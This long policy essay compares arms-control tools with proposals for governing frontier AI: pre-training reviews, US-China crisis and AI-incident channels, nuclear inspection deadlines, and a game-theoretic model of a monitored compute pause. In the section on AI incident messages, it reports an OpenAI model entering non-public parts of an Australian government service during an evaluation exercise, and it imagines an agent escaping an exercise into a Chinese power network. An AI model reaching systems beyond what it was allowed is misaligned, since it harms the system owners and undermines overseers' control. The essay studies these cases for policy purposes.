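Dario Amodei's plan of November 2026 would add reviews that the accord lacks. Besides the waiting period, it would require companies at or near the frontier to assess risks before training a new model, before using it internally and before releasing it. A government agency or government-licensed outside testers would test and audit the models. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the authorities could follow set procedures to block a model's training, internal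 use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk or its safeguards fell short of the standard for its level of capability.

This is a veto, and it comes early enough to matter. It could also slow the race, because a company that raced ahead of its safeguards might have to stop. But if companies could meet the safety standards without slowing down, they would still be free to race much as Gan describes.

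David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Sacks argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses that make many small custom models cannot (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). This objection is weak if the law covers only companies near the frontier, since it would not apply to most small firms. It would be stronger if Congress widened the law's scope or if a small firm reached the frontier cheaply.

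Sacks makes a better point in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), where he disputes METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The column cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without approving one new major carrier. Licensing the evaluators would let the government reject those with conflicts of interest, but many of the experts it would need have worked for the companies or share their funders. The column also argues that Amodei's September essay ignored legal liability. The November plan addresses this by keeping companies liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they have followed the rules.

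Other critics want less industry influence and tougher rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for slowing it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). In early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws.

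A government could also misuse a power to block models, for example to punish a company it disliked. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, wants any restriction to come with public disclosure and access to the courts, and perhaps a way for Congress to override it. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in September went further. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, that the Commerce Department would ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, and an independent evaluator's assessment would support the request.

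The court would protect companies from arbitrary officials, but the government would have to make its case before work stopped. Under a licence, a company could not begin until it had shown that its safeguards were good enough. The choice matters most during training, which may last only a few months. If the judge took that long to decide, the company could finish the model first, just as preparations for Mike were already far advanced when the consultants sought to postpone it.

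## Crisis channels and incident notification between rivals

Crisis channels let a government ask a rival about an incident before responding to it. Reviewers can tell a government how dangerous its own technology is, but not what a rival intends. A second sensor may show that a missile warning is false, but no sensor can show whether a real explosion, collision or computer intrusion was deliberate. Often only the rival government can find that out, and it may need time to do so.

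These channels are confidence-building measures, usually non-binding steps that reduce misreading between rivals. They don't limit anyone's weapons.

### Five channels between Washington and Moscow

| Channel | Who sits at each end | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Operators at the Pentagon and in Moscow who pass messages to the leaders | Urgent messages of any kind, with no duty to report |
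| Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | Nobody of its own; urgent notices go by hotline | Unexplained nuclear incidents, unidentified objects on warning systems, and planned missile launches towards the other country that leave national territory |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Ships' captains, and naval attachés afterwards | Signals about manoeuvres, warnings of hazardous exercises, and reports of collisions |
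| Standing Consultative Commission, 1972 | A commissioner, a deputy and staff from each government | Questions and complaints about compliance with treaties |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Duty officers in the US State Department and the Soviet defence ministry | Notices of missile launches and, later, treaty data |

The hotline followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, when a long letter from Nikita Khrushchev took about half a day to reach President Kennedy in English. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled giving his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. The hotline used teleprinters instead of telephones, and each side wrote in its own language, which left time to translate and think.

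The Moscow-Washington hotline's clearest success came during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Premier Alexei Kosygin that US carrier aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was entering the war. But a hotline can also make threats clearer. Two days later, Kosygin used the line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped fighting, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria.

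The 1971 agreement added a duty to report, but each government judges for itself which events are serious enough to report. On 9 November 1979, American warning computers displayed a large Soviet attack because somebody had fed them exercise data. Officers checked the radars and satellites and dismissed the alarm within minutes, and the United States did not tell Moscow. After newspapers reported the alarm, Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Jimmy Carter. Carter might have replied that an alarm his officers had already dismissed created no risk of war.

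Even a prompt notice helps only if it reaches the right person. In January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a Norwegian research rocket that looked as if it might be a submarine-launched missile, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the notice to the radar crews. Analysts disagree about how close Russia came to responding.

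The Incidents at Sea Agreement also reduced the number of events that needed explaining. In the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft regularly harassed one another, and some collided. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other and forbade them to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Officers from the two navies met each year to review incidents, and American officials reported far fewer serious ones by the early 1980s. Better relations may explain some of the early improvement, but the meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. The agreement could not stop deliberate acts, such as the Soviet bumping of two American warships in the Black Sea in February 1988 to enforce a claim to territorial waters.

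The Standing Consultative Commission gave the United States and the Soviet Union a private place to raise suspicions before acting on them. In 1975 the United States complained that the Soviet Union was testing an air-defence radar in a way that the ABM Treaty prohibited, and the tests soon stopped. The Soviet Union complained about shelters that hid American missile silos during construction work, and the United States changed them. But the commission couldn't settle a dispute over a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which American satellites found in 1983. The Soviet Union insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted only in 1989 that it violated the treaty.

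The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers handle routine messages in fixed formats, around the clock. Under New START alone, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. This means that the equipment worked and somebody was always there to answer, but it doesn't show that the centres prevented a war. War on the Rocks (2026) reports that the two countries extended the centres' role to computer incidents in 2013, and that President Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

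### When China did not answer

The United States and China have had a direct line between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The United States said the bombing was a mistake, but President Jiang Zemin would not take President Bill Clinton's call for about a week.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, tried for hours to find a senior Chinese official who would speak to him. A similar problem arose on 4 February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with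 his Chinese counterpart, but China refused, later saying that the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

These refusals probably have several causes. Chinese officials may have to stay silent until their leaders agree on a position. Beijing also withholds military contact to show displeasure, as it did after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Some Chinese officials have also compared crisis channels to a seat belt for a speeding driver. They worry that the channels would make American patrols near China's coast safer and therefore more common, a concern that resembles the stability-instability paradox.

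The significance of an unanswered call depends on how often the caller expects its rival to answer. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that an incident was an attack. If its rival normally answers after 90% of accidents and 60% of attacks, silence should raise the government's estimate to 80%. If the rival never answers in a crisis, silence leaves the estimate at 50%, and the line is useless. An unreliable line may be more dangerous than none, because the caller may mistake an ordinary bureaucratic delay for a sign of guilt.

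### The AI incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the talks drifted towards trade and politics, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue.

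Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September and left chip export controls out of the discussion. The two presidents accepted the idea at their Washington summit that week. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers it in three sentences, which establish a dialogue on "risks and benefits related to AI", set the next exchange for November, and announce an agreement to create a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The ministry adds that the two militaries will conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House fact sheet in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication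 channel* (2026) is almost the same, but uses "super intelligence" in place of AI.

Neither text defines an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the channel. On the eve of the November summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public answer to either question, or to what a government should do after an alert. War on the Rocks points out that the arrangement also lacks any means of verification or enforcement.

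On 10 November Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and let the countries compare methods of testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). China's summary of the September agreement had not mentioned testing.

Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result Bessent announced was the promise to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government seems to have published terms for the incident channel by early December. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

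Meanwhile, the race continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said on 20 November that the military promise had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

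### What a message about an AI agent would need to contain

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that reports health insurance statistics. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' preview of the AI safety talks, doubts that Washington or Beijing would know how to reassure the other if an AI agent entered sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure.

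Suppose an American company's agent escapes a similar exercise and enters the network of a Chinese electricity company. A useful message would include most of the following:

| Content | Use to China | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Which company runs the agent, and whether anyone ordered the intrusion | Helps distinguish an accident from an attack | Admits fault |
| The network addresses and accounts that the agent used, with times | China can check them against its own records and block the agent | Exposes some of the company's systems |
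| Whether the agent has stopped | China can see whether the activity ends | Little, if the claim is true |
| What the agent read, copied or changed, and which software flaws it used | China can repair the damage | May give up flaws that American spies want to keep |
| What investigators still don't know, and when they will write again | A later correction looks less like a lie | Little |

The details matter because an attacker would also call the intrusion an accident. Suppose again that China thinks an attack and an accident are equally likely, and that the United States would claim an accident in 90% of real accidents and 60% of attacks. The claim alone lowers China's estimate of the chance of an attack only from 50% to 40%. If the message also contains details that China can check, and that an attacker could and would supply in only 5% of attacks, the estimate falls to about 5%.

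The government would first have to learn about the intrusion. The Cold War channels mostly carried news of what the governments' own forces had done, but companies run frontier AI. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, notes that some recent intrusions came to light only because the companies reported them. Even a perfect line between capitals is no use until the company decides to tell Washington. A law requiring companies to report such intrusions within hours would probably improve the channel more than better equipment would.

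Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed safeguards shortly before the September summit, in work that grew out of a long-running unofficial dialogue. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports the experts' warning that a government might have only minutes to judge whether an AI system's interference with its nuclear command network was an attack. According to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*, Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline that officials could use to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The article adds that experts doubt the existing military line works well in a fast crisis.

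Two automated cyber defences could attack each other before anybody picked up a telephone, so a hotline can't prevent that exchange. It can still help leaders decide what to do next, but only if the message reaches the officers who are considering retaliation. If finance officials ran the channel because Bessent had negotiated it, an alert might not reach those officers, just as Norway's 1995 notice of a rocket launch didn't reach Russia's radar operators.

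Governments should also be able to use the channel to ask each other questions. According to War on the Rocks, Washington and Beijing came close to war in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran, because of false intelligence that an AI system had produced. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology industry paid more attention to imaginary disasters. Bessent describes a channel that a government would use to report trouble with its own models. But in a case like this one, the government with the faulty system doesn't know that anything is wrong, so it needs to ask its rival whether the reported action took place.

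A definition of an incident that lists protected systems could be less vague than the 1971 agreement. Jiang proposes protecting nuclear command, energy, finance and health care. If each government had to report any unauthorised entry into those networks by an AI agent, less would depend on the sender's judgement, though neither government is likely to report intrusions by its own spies.

### A first step or a substitute for limits

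Supporters of modest measures think the alternative is no agreement at all. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) considers binding limits probably out of reach for now and recommends that each country make its own AI safer while exchanging some methods for testing models. He argues that leaders who have no information about the other side's precautions will assume there are none. Officials do not need to believe each other's promises, because a detailed conversation shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger. In the race models, such conversations could make a state less reckless if it had been overestimating its rival's willingness to skip precautions, but they would not restrain a rival that really was skipping them.

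MacCarthy and Schonander also want technical experts to meet regularly, without bargaining. They think agreed red lines might follow once the two sides trust each other more. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) stresses the need for a habit of talking. The unanswered calls of 2001 and 2023 support this point. On the Chinese side, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also calls for stronger channels for major AI incidents, because governments may increasingly mistake technical failures for hostile acts.

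Critics disagree about what should replace such modest measures. Al-Sayed calls a channel modelled on the risk reduction centres pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies, and warns that talks between states can hide the developers' responsibility for accidents. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander cite, wants the dialogue to aim for some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. Matthew Kroenig, in a *Foreign Policy* article listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *WORLD ROUNDUP Trump’s Axis of Ignorance*, thinks the United States should focus on winning until it can trust Beijing. War on the Rocks broadly supports such measures but warns that negotiating them can become an end in itself and that states can easily abandon them. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under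 the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness.

Cold War evidence is mixed on whether crisis channels help restrain an arms race. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 nuclear warheads in 1963, when the hotline opened, to about 40,000 in 1986, so the hotline did not slow the race. But the risk reduction centres later carried the notifications required by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which made the treaty's limits easier to implement. In both periods, the governments' willingness to accept limits seems to have depended on things other than these channels.

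The same is probably true of AI. Trump was already reluctant to add guardrails in September, so the channel did not displace limits he was about to accept. It could displace limits later if a government under real pressure to slow down offered more talks instead.

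## Inspection and the time it gives to respond

Inspection lets a government check for itself whether a rival is keeping an agreement, whereas a crisis channel carries only what the rival chooses to say. Inspection matters most if the rival attempts a breakout, a rapid move, secret or open, past an agreed limit. A government that expects to detect a breakout too late to respond has a reason to attempt one first.

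The response window is the time left to act between the discovery of a breakout and the moment it becomes decisive. If the breakout needs time $B$ to become decisive, detecting it takes $D$, and a response takes $A$ to work, then

$$w = B - D - A$$

Suppose a breakout takes 12 months, inspectors detect it after one month, and a response takes three. The government then has eight months to check the evidence and decide what to do. If the breakout takes only three months, the response would have to begin a month before inspectors detected anything, so the government could protect itself only by acting on suspicion.

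Limits on material or equipment lengthen $B$, inspections shorten $D$, and preparing a response in advance shortens $A$. In the test for a hasty decision, a wide window lowers $r$, the extra chance that the rival finishes first, because a waiting state can restart in time. Without inspectors, a competitor can build the kind of hidden lead that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

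The UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. It defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount with which a state might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The agency then estimates the conversion time, or how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. It assumes the worst case, in which the state has already built the factories, tested the process and made all the non-nuclear parts.

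A timeliness goal sets how soon inspectors should detect the diversion of one significant quantity. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary gives these goals for states that the agency has not yet cleared of undeclared nuclear activity:

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds of either | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
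| Either one in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

In every row, the goal is at least as long as the longest conversion time. A fully prepared state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish the bomb parts about three weeks before the inspectors' deadline. Inspections alone would give no time to respond to such a state. The goals are still useful, because few states could prepare everything without anyone noticing, and a single bomb rarely decides a contest.

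Inspectors also need time because some of their alarms are false. When the agency wants a high chance of detecting missing material, it plans its sampling to give a 90% chance, and it usually accepts a false-alarm rate of up to 5%. If one in a thousand inventories hid a diversion, fewer than 2% of alarms would be real at a 5% false-alarm rate, so a government that acted on the first alarm would almost certainly be responding to a false one.

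States can also deceive inspectors. The IAEA plans for states using dummy fuel assemblies or borrowing material from another site during an inspection. A state might instead remove a little material at a time, and inspectors try to detect this by balancing the material accounts over a longer period.

### Lengthening Iran's breakout

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked mainly by lengthening the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. That time was two to three months before the agreement, and the White House said the agreement would raise it to at least a year for the first decade. Iran had to cut its stock of enriched uranium by 98% and, for ten years, could not enrich uranium with its advanced centrifuges. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA* notes that the year covered only making the material, and that building a weapon would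 have taken longer.

If inspectors detected a dash within a month, other governments would have had about 11 months to respond, compared with one or two before the agreement. The Henry Jackson Society, a British think tank, considered even a year extremely short. This criticism applies more strongly to a secret plant, which inspectors might not find for years, than to the declared sites, where the agreement allowed round-the-clock surveillance.

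The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. By December 2020 the breakout time was down to three or four months, according to the Arms Control Association (2021).

In June 2025 the United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites, destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. Before the attacks it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That is more than ten significant quantities. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that Western governments complained in November 2026 that the IAEA had lost track of this stock for a year and a half. The IAEA aims to detect any diversion of such material within one month.

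The bombing probably made a breakout slower, but it also left other governments less able to detect one. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction has the same weakness, because a state that sabotages its rival's project may lose the access it needs to judge whether the rival has restarted it.

### Counting missiles without revealing their secrets

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but many of the banned missiles were on mobile launchers that could move at night. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) recount that the Soviet Union refused, and that American officials later decided they could not accept their own proposal either, since it would have let Soviet inspectors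 into sensitive American factories.

The treaty allowed more limited inspections. Inspectors checked each side's declared missiles, watched their destruction and made a limited number of short-notice visits each year. Each country also stationed inspectors permanently at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, made a permitted missile whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned one. American inspectors used an X-ray scanner that could distinguish the two without revealing much about the permitted missile's design. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

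The START treaties limited long-range nuclear forces instead of banning them, so inspectors had to count what remained. Under New START, each country could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and the hosts showed them how many warheads it carried, keeping the warheads covered to hide their design.

Such visits cover only a sample of a country's bases. Suppose one of 30 bases hides extra warheads and inspectors visit ten bases at random each year. They have a one in three chance of visiting that base in the first year, and about a 70% chance within three years. This is fast enough if a cheater would need many years to threaten the other side's secure second strike, but far too slow for a breakout that takes months.

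The right to inspect also has to last as long as the limit. INF inspections ended in 2001, although the ban was permanent. The United States later accused Russia of developing and deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019. By then neither government had a right to send inspectors to check the accusation.

### Why states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections revealing enough to prove compliance may also show an enemy how to attack. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, one state may arm secretly while another watches it. Let $\lambda$ be the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and $\tau$ the chance that the other state detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. Arming costs $k$ and brings a gain of $G$ if it succeeds, while $S$ is the most that the cheater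 can lose if the deal collapses. Leaving out discounting, the state keeps the deal if

$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge \lambda G - k$$

With $S = 2$, $G = 8$ and $k = 0.2$, inspectors need a detection rate of about 22% when $\lambda = 0.1$. If the programme is twice as likely to succeed in each period, they need about 63%. But the inspecting state may learn so much from more intrusive inspections that it would rather attack than keep its side of the deal. If that happens at any detection rate above 50%, a deal is possible with the slower programme but not with the faster one.

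The trade-off helps explain which weapons the great powers limited between the world wars. Spies could see a battleship under construction, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on armies and aircraft needed them, because countries could quickly mobilize conscripts and convert civilian factories to war production. Britain resisted inspection, partly because inspectors would have discovered how small its stocks of war material were, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to protect it.

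By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. The security office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and a proper search had to include the palaces where he lived. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

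Coe and Vaynman think that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided the war. That may be too confident, since a government that wanted Saddam gone might not have accepted proof of disarmament as enough. Their evidence is stronger for the INF Treaty, because officials on both sides explicitly weighed the risk to their secrets and agreed once they found a less revealing inspection method. The new Soviet leadership had also concluded that its generals were using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can enable arms control.

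A third party could reduce the danger by reporting only whether a state has complied. But both sides would have to trust it, and Iraq had good reason to distrust inspectors who came in the name of the United Nations.

### An AI pause that becomes harder to keep

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause AI capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. One is six months behind the other. Gan asks how long the follower would need to reach the level at which the leader paused if it secretly broke the pause, and whether monitoring could deter it from trying.

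A follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. But both countries continue to install chips, and their compute doubles every six months, so a follower that waits before cheating starts from the same level of AI with more compute. Its catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after one year of the pause and 5.74 months after two. The gap in capability, which outsiders would probably watch, stays the same.

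In the game, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one races while the other stays paused, the racing country gets 3.2 and the paused one gets 0.6. These payoffs come from assumed values and risks. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the outcome is worth 4, which the countries split equally if they behave alike. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff and racing subtracts 0.8, so a joint pause is worth $0.9 \times (1 + 2) - 0.2 = 2.5$ to each country.

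Monitoring detects a dash at an average rate of $m$ times a month. If the leader can restart immediately, it has the whole catch-up time $T$ in which to detect the dash, and the chance that it does so is $1 - e^{-mT}$. A follower caught in time gets the racing payoff of 1.0. It therefore complies if

$$2.5 \ge 1.0\,(1 - e^{-mT}) + 3.2\,e^{-mT}, \quad \text{or} \quad mT \ge \ln\frac{2.2}{1.5} \approx 0.383$$

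Monitoring costs each country $27m$. Neither will pay more than 1.5, its gain from pausing together instead of racing, so $m$ can be at most $1.5 / 27 = 0.0556$. Deterring cheating requires $m$ to be at least $0.383 / T$, where $T$ is the catch-up time in months. Both conditions can hold only if $T$ is at least $0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89$ months. The catch-up time falls below this in month 18.9, and from then on the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth.

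| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying up to 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

This level of monitoring makes cheating unprofitable, but a dash would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring and cost 5.2 at the start of the pause, far more than either country would pay. A government that worries more about being wrong than about its rival's incentives might therefore never sign.

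### What moves the date

Gan's dates are illustrations and not forecasts. Nobody has measured the payoffs or the cost of monitoring, and the six-month gap and 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The inputs matter a great deal:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
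| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader's own secret dash also gets faster | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer. Gan applies a simulated 32% cut to the 10% chance of catastrophe, which raises the value of pausing together and lowers the critical catch-up time to 5.44 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause has less time left at month 31.8 than a dash would take. The leader would restart on schedule before the follower caught up, so cooperation does not actually fail that month.

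The main example also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a dash by the leader. But growing compute would speed up the leader too. If the dash becomes decisive once the leader has made as much progress as a full-speed race makes in its first 12 months, cooperation ends in month 12.4. If it becomes decisive only when the leader has finished the whole race to AI that surpasses human experts, cooperation still ends in month 18.9.

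If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up, and that is too short for an agreement at the assumed monitoring cost. This gives the United States an argument for keeping its lead in chips during a pause. China could reply that an agreement is worth little to China if it works only while China stays behind, and the model partly supports this. If the leader would win 55% of control in an open race instead of 50%, the follower gains less from cooperating and the agreement lasts only until month 10.8.

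Detection is also useless unless the victim is willing to respond. In the main example, the leader's payoff is 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it waits, so its threat to restart is credible. If racing is dangerous enough, the leader would rather be overtaken than restart. The scenario's own risk of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race from the start of the pause. When Gan uses that figure, the threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation then holds only until month 10.4.

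The model may overstate what a successful dash achieves. In Gan's simulation, a follower that overtakes a paused leader still finishes second if the leader restarts on schedule, because the leader has far more compute. The dash is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example in a war. On the other hand, lost secrets or false alarms could end cooperation sooner than in the model, which includes neither, although its monitoring cost does cover staff and equipment.

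Gan also takes the growth of compute as given. An agreement that stopped countries from adding chips would keep the catch-up time from shrinking, at least until better algorithms began to shorten it. That could matter for Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project that includes a five-year pause.

### What inspectors could check in AI

Nuclear inspectors can calculate breakout time from a state's uranium and centrifuges. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that nobody can yet do the same for AI, because researchers cannot reliably predict what a given amount of compute will produce. Inspectors can also find enriched uranium long after it was made, but a finished computation leaves no physical trace. Negotiators would therefore have to decide how often to inspect without knowing the breakout time, and allow for surprises.

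Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports halting the development of superintelligence, have examined what governments could verify. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers a ban on training above a set amount of compute. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to enforce a ban on certain research. Together they suggest the following picture:

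| What to check | Methods | How ready they are | What could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Factory and sales records, site visits, chips that report their location | Records and visits use familiar methods; tamper-resistant location reports are a proposal | Smuggled chips and chips at military sites |
| Data centres | Resident inspectors, satellite images, power use | Nuclear power plants already have resident inspectors | Sites that nobody has declared |
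| Training runs | Devices that distinguish training from ordinary use, review of training code | Prototypes and demonstrations | Training spread over many small sites |
| Restricted research | Whistleblowers, interviews, automated review of code | People-based methods could start soon; automated review needs more work | Small experiments and secret projects |

Chips are the best place to begin inspections, because a handful of factories make almost all the advanced ones and relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Inspectors could count the chips much as they counted missiles.

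Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Barnett writes that monitoring devices must advance beyond prototypes and withstand attack by a state. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose something more ambitious, a secure processor attached to each chip that would block forbidden computations without sending information to anyone. If governments trusted none of these devices, they could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. That would be convincing, but governments would lose the benefits of existing AI systems.

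Reviewing code raises the transparency–security trade-off because a rival's inspector could learn how to build a better model. Scher suggests that an AI system could read the code and report only violations, much as the X-ray scanner at Votkinsk identified banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. But inspectors would have to know that the system had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it. This would be harder than scanning a missile stage, which cannot be rewritten to look harmless.

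The methods for finding secret projects are older, and Scher rates whistleblowers and intelligence agencies as the most useful. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than \$2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. Scher also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state. No government has ever used this right, which suggests that a power to inspect can exist for decades without any government being willing to accept the political consequences of using it.

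### Hidden computers and models that nobody can delete

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Developers used fewer than eight high-end chips, or the equivalent, to work out about half of the new methods in the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more compute. If it tried its new methods in a monitored data centre, inspectors reviewing the training code could notice them.

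The number of people who can advance frontier AI is also small, perhaps tens of thousands, and a government that recruited many of them for a secret project would risk attracting attention. This safeguard weakens as AI takes over research. AI in a hidden data centre could then do the research, leaving fewer people to interview or to become whistleblowers.

Better algorithms would also weaken a limit on compute. Barnett cites estimates that they reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years at the lower rate and 28 at the higher. The estimates differ too much to plan around, but even at the lower rate, an agreement lasting several years would have to restrict research or keep lowering its limit.

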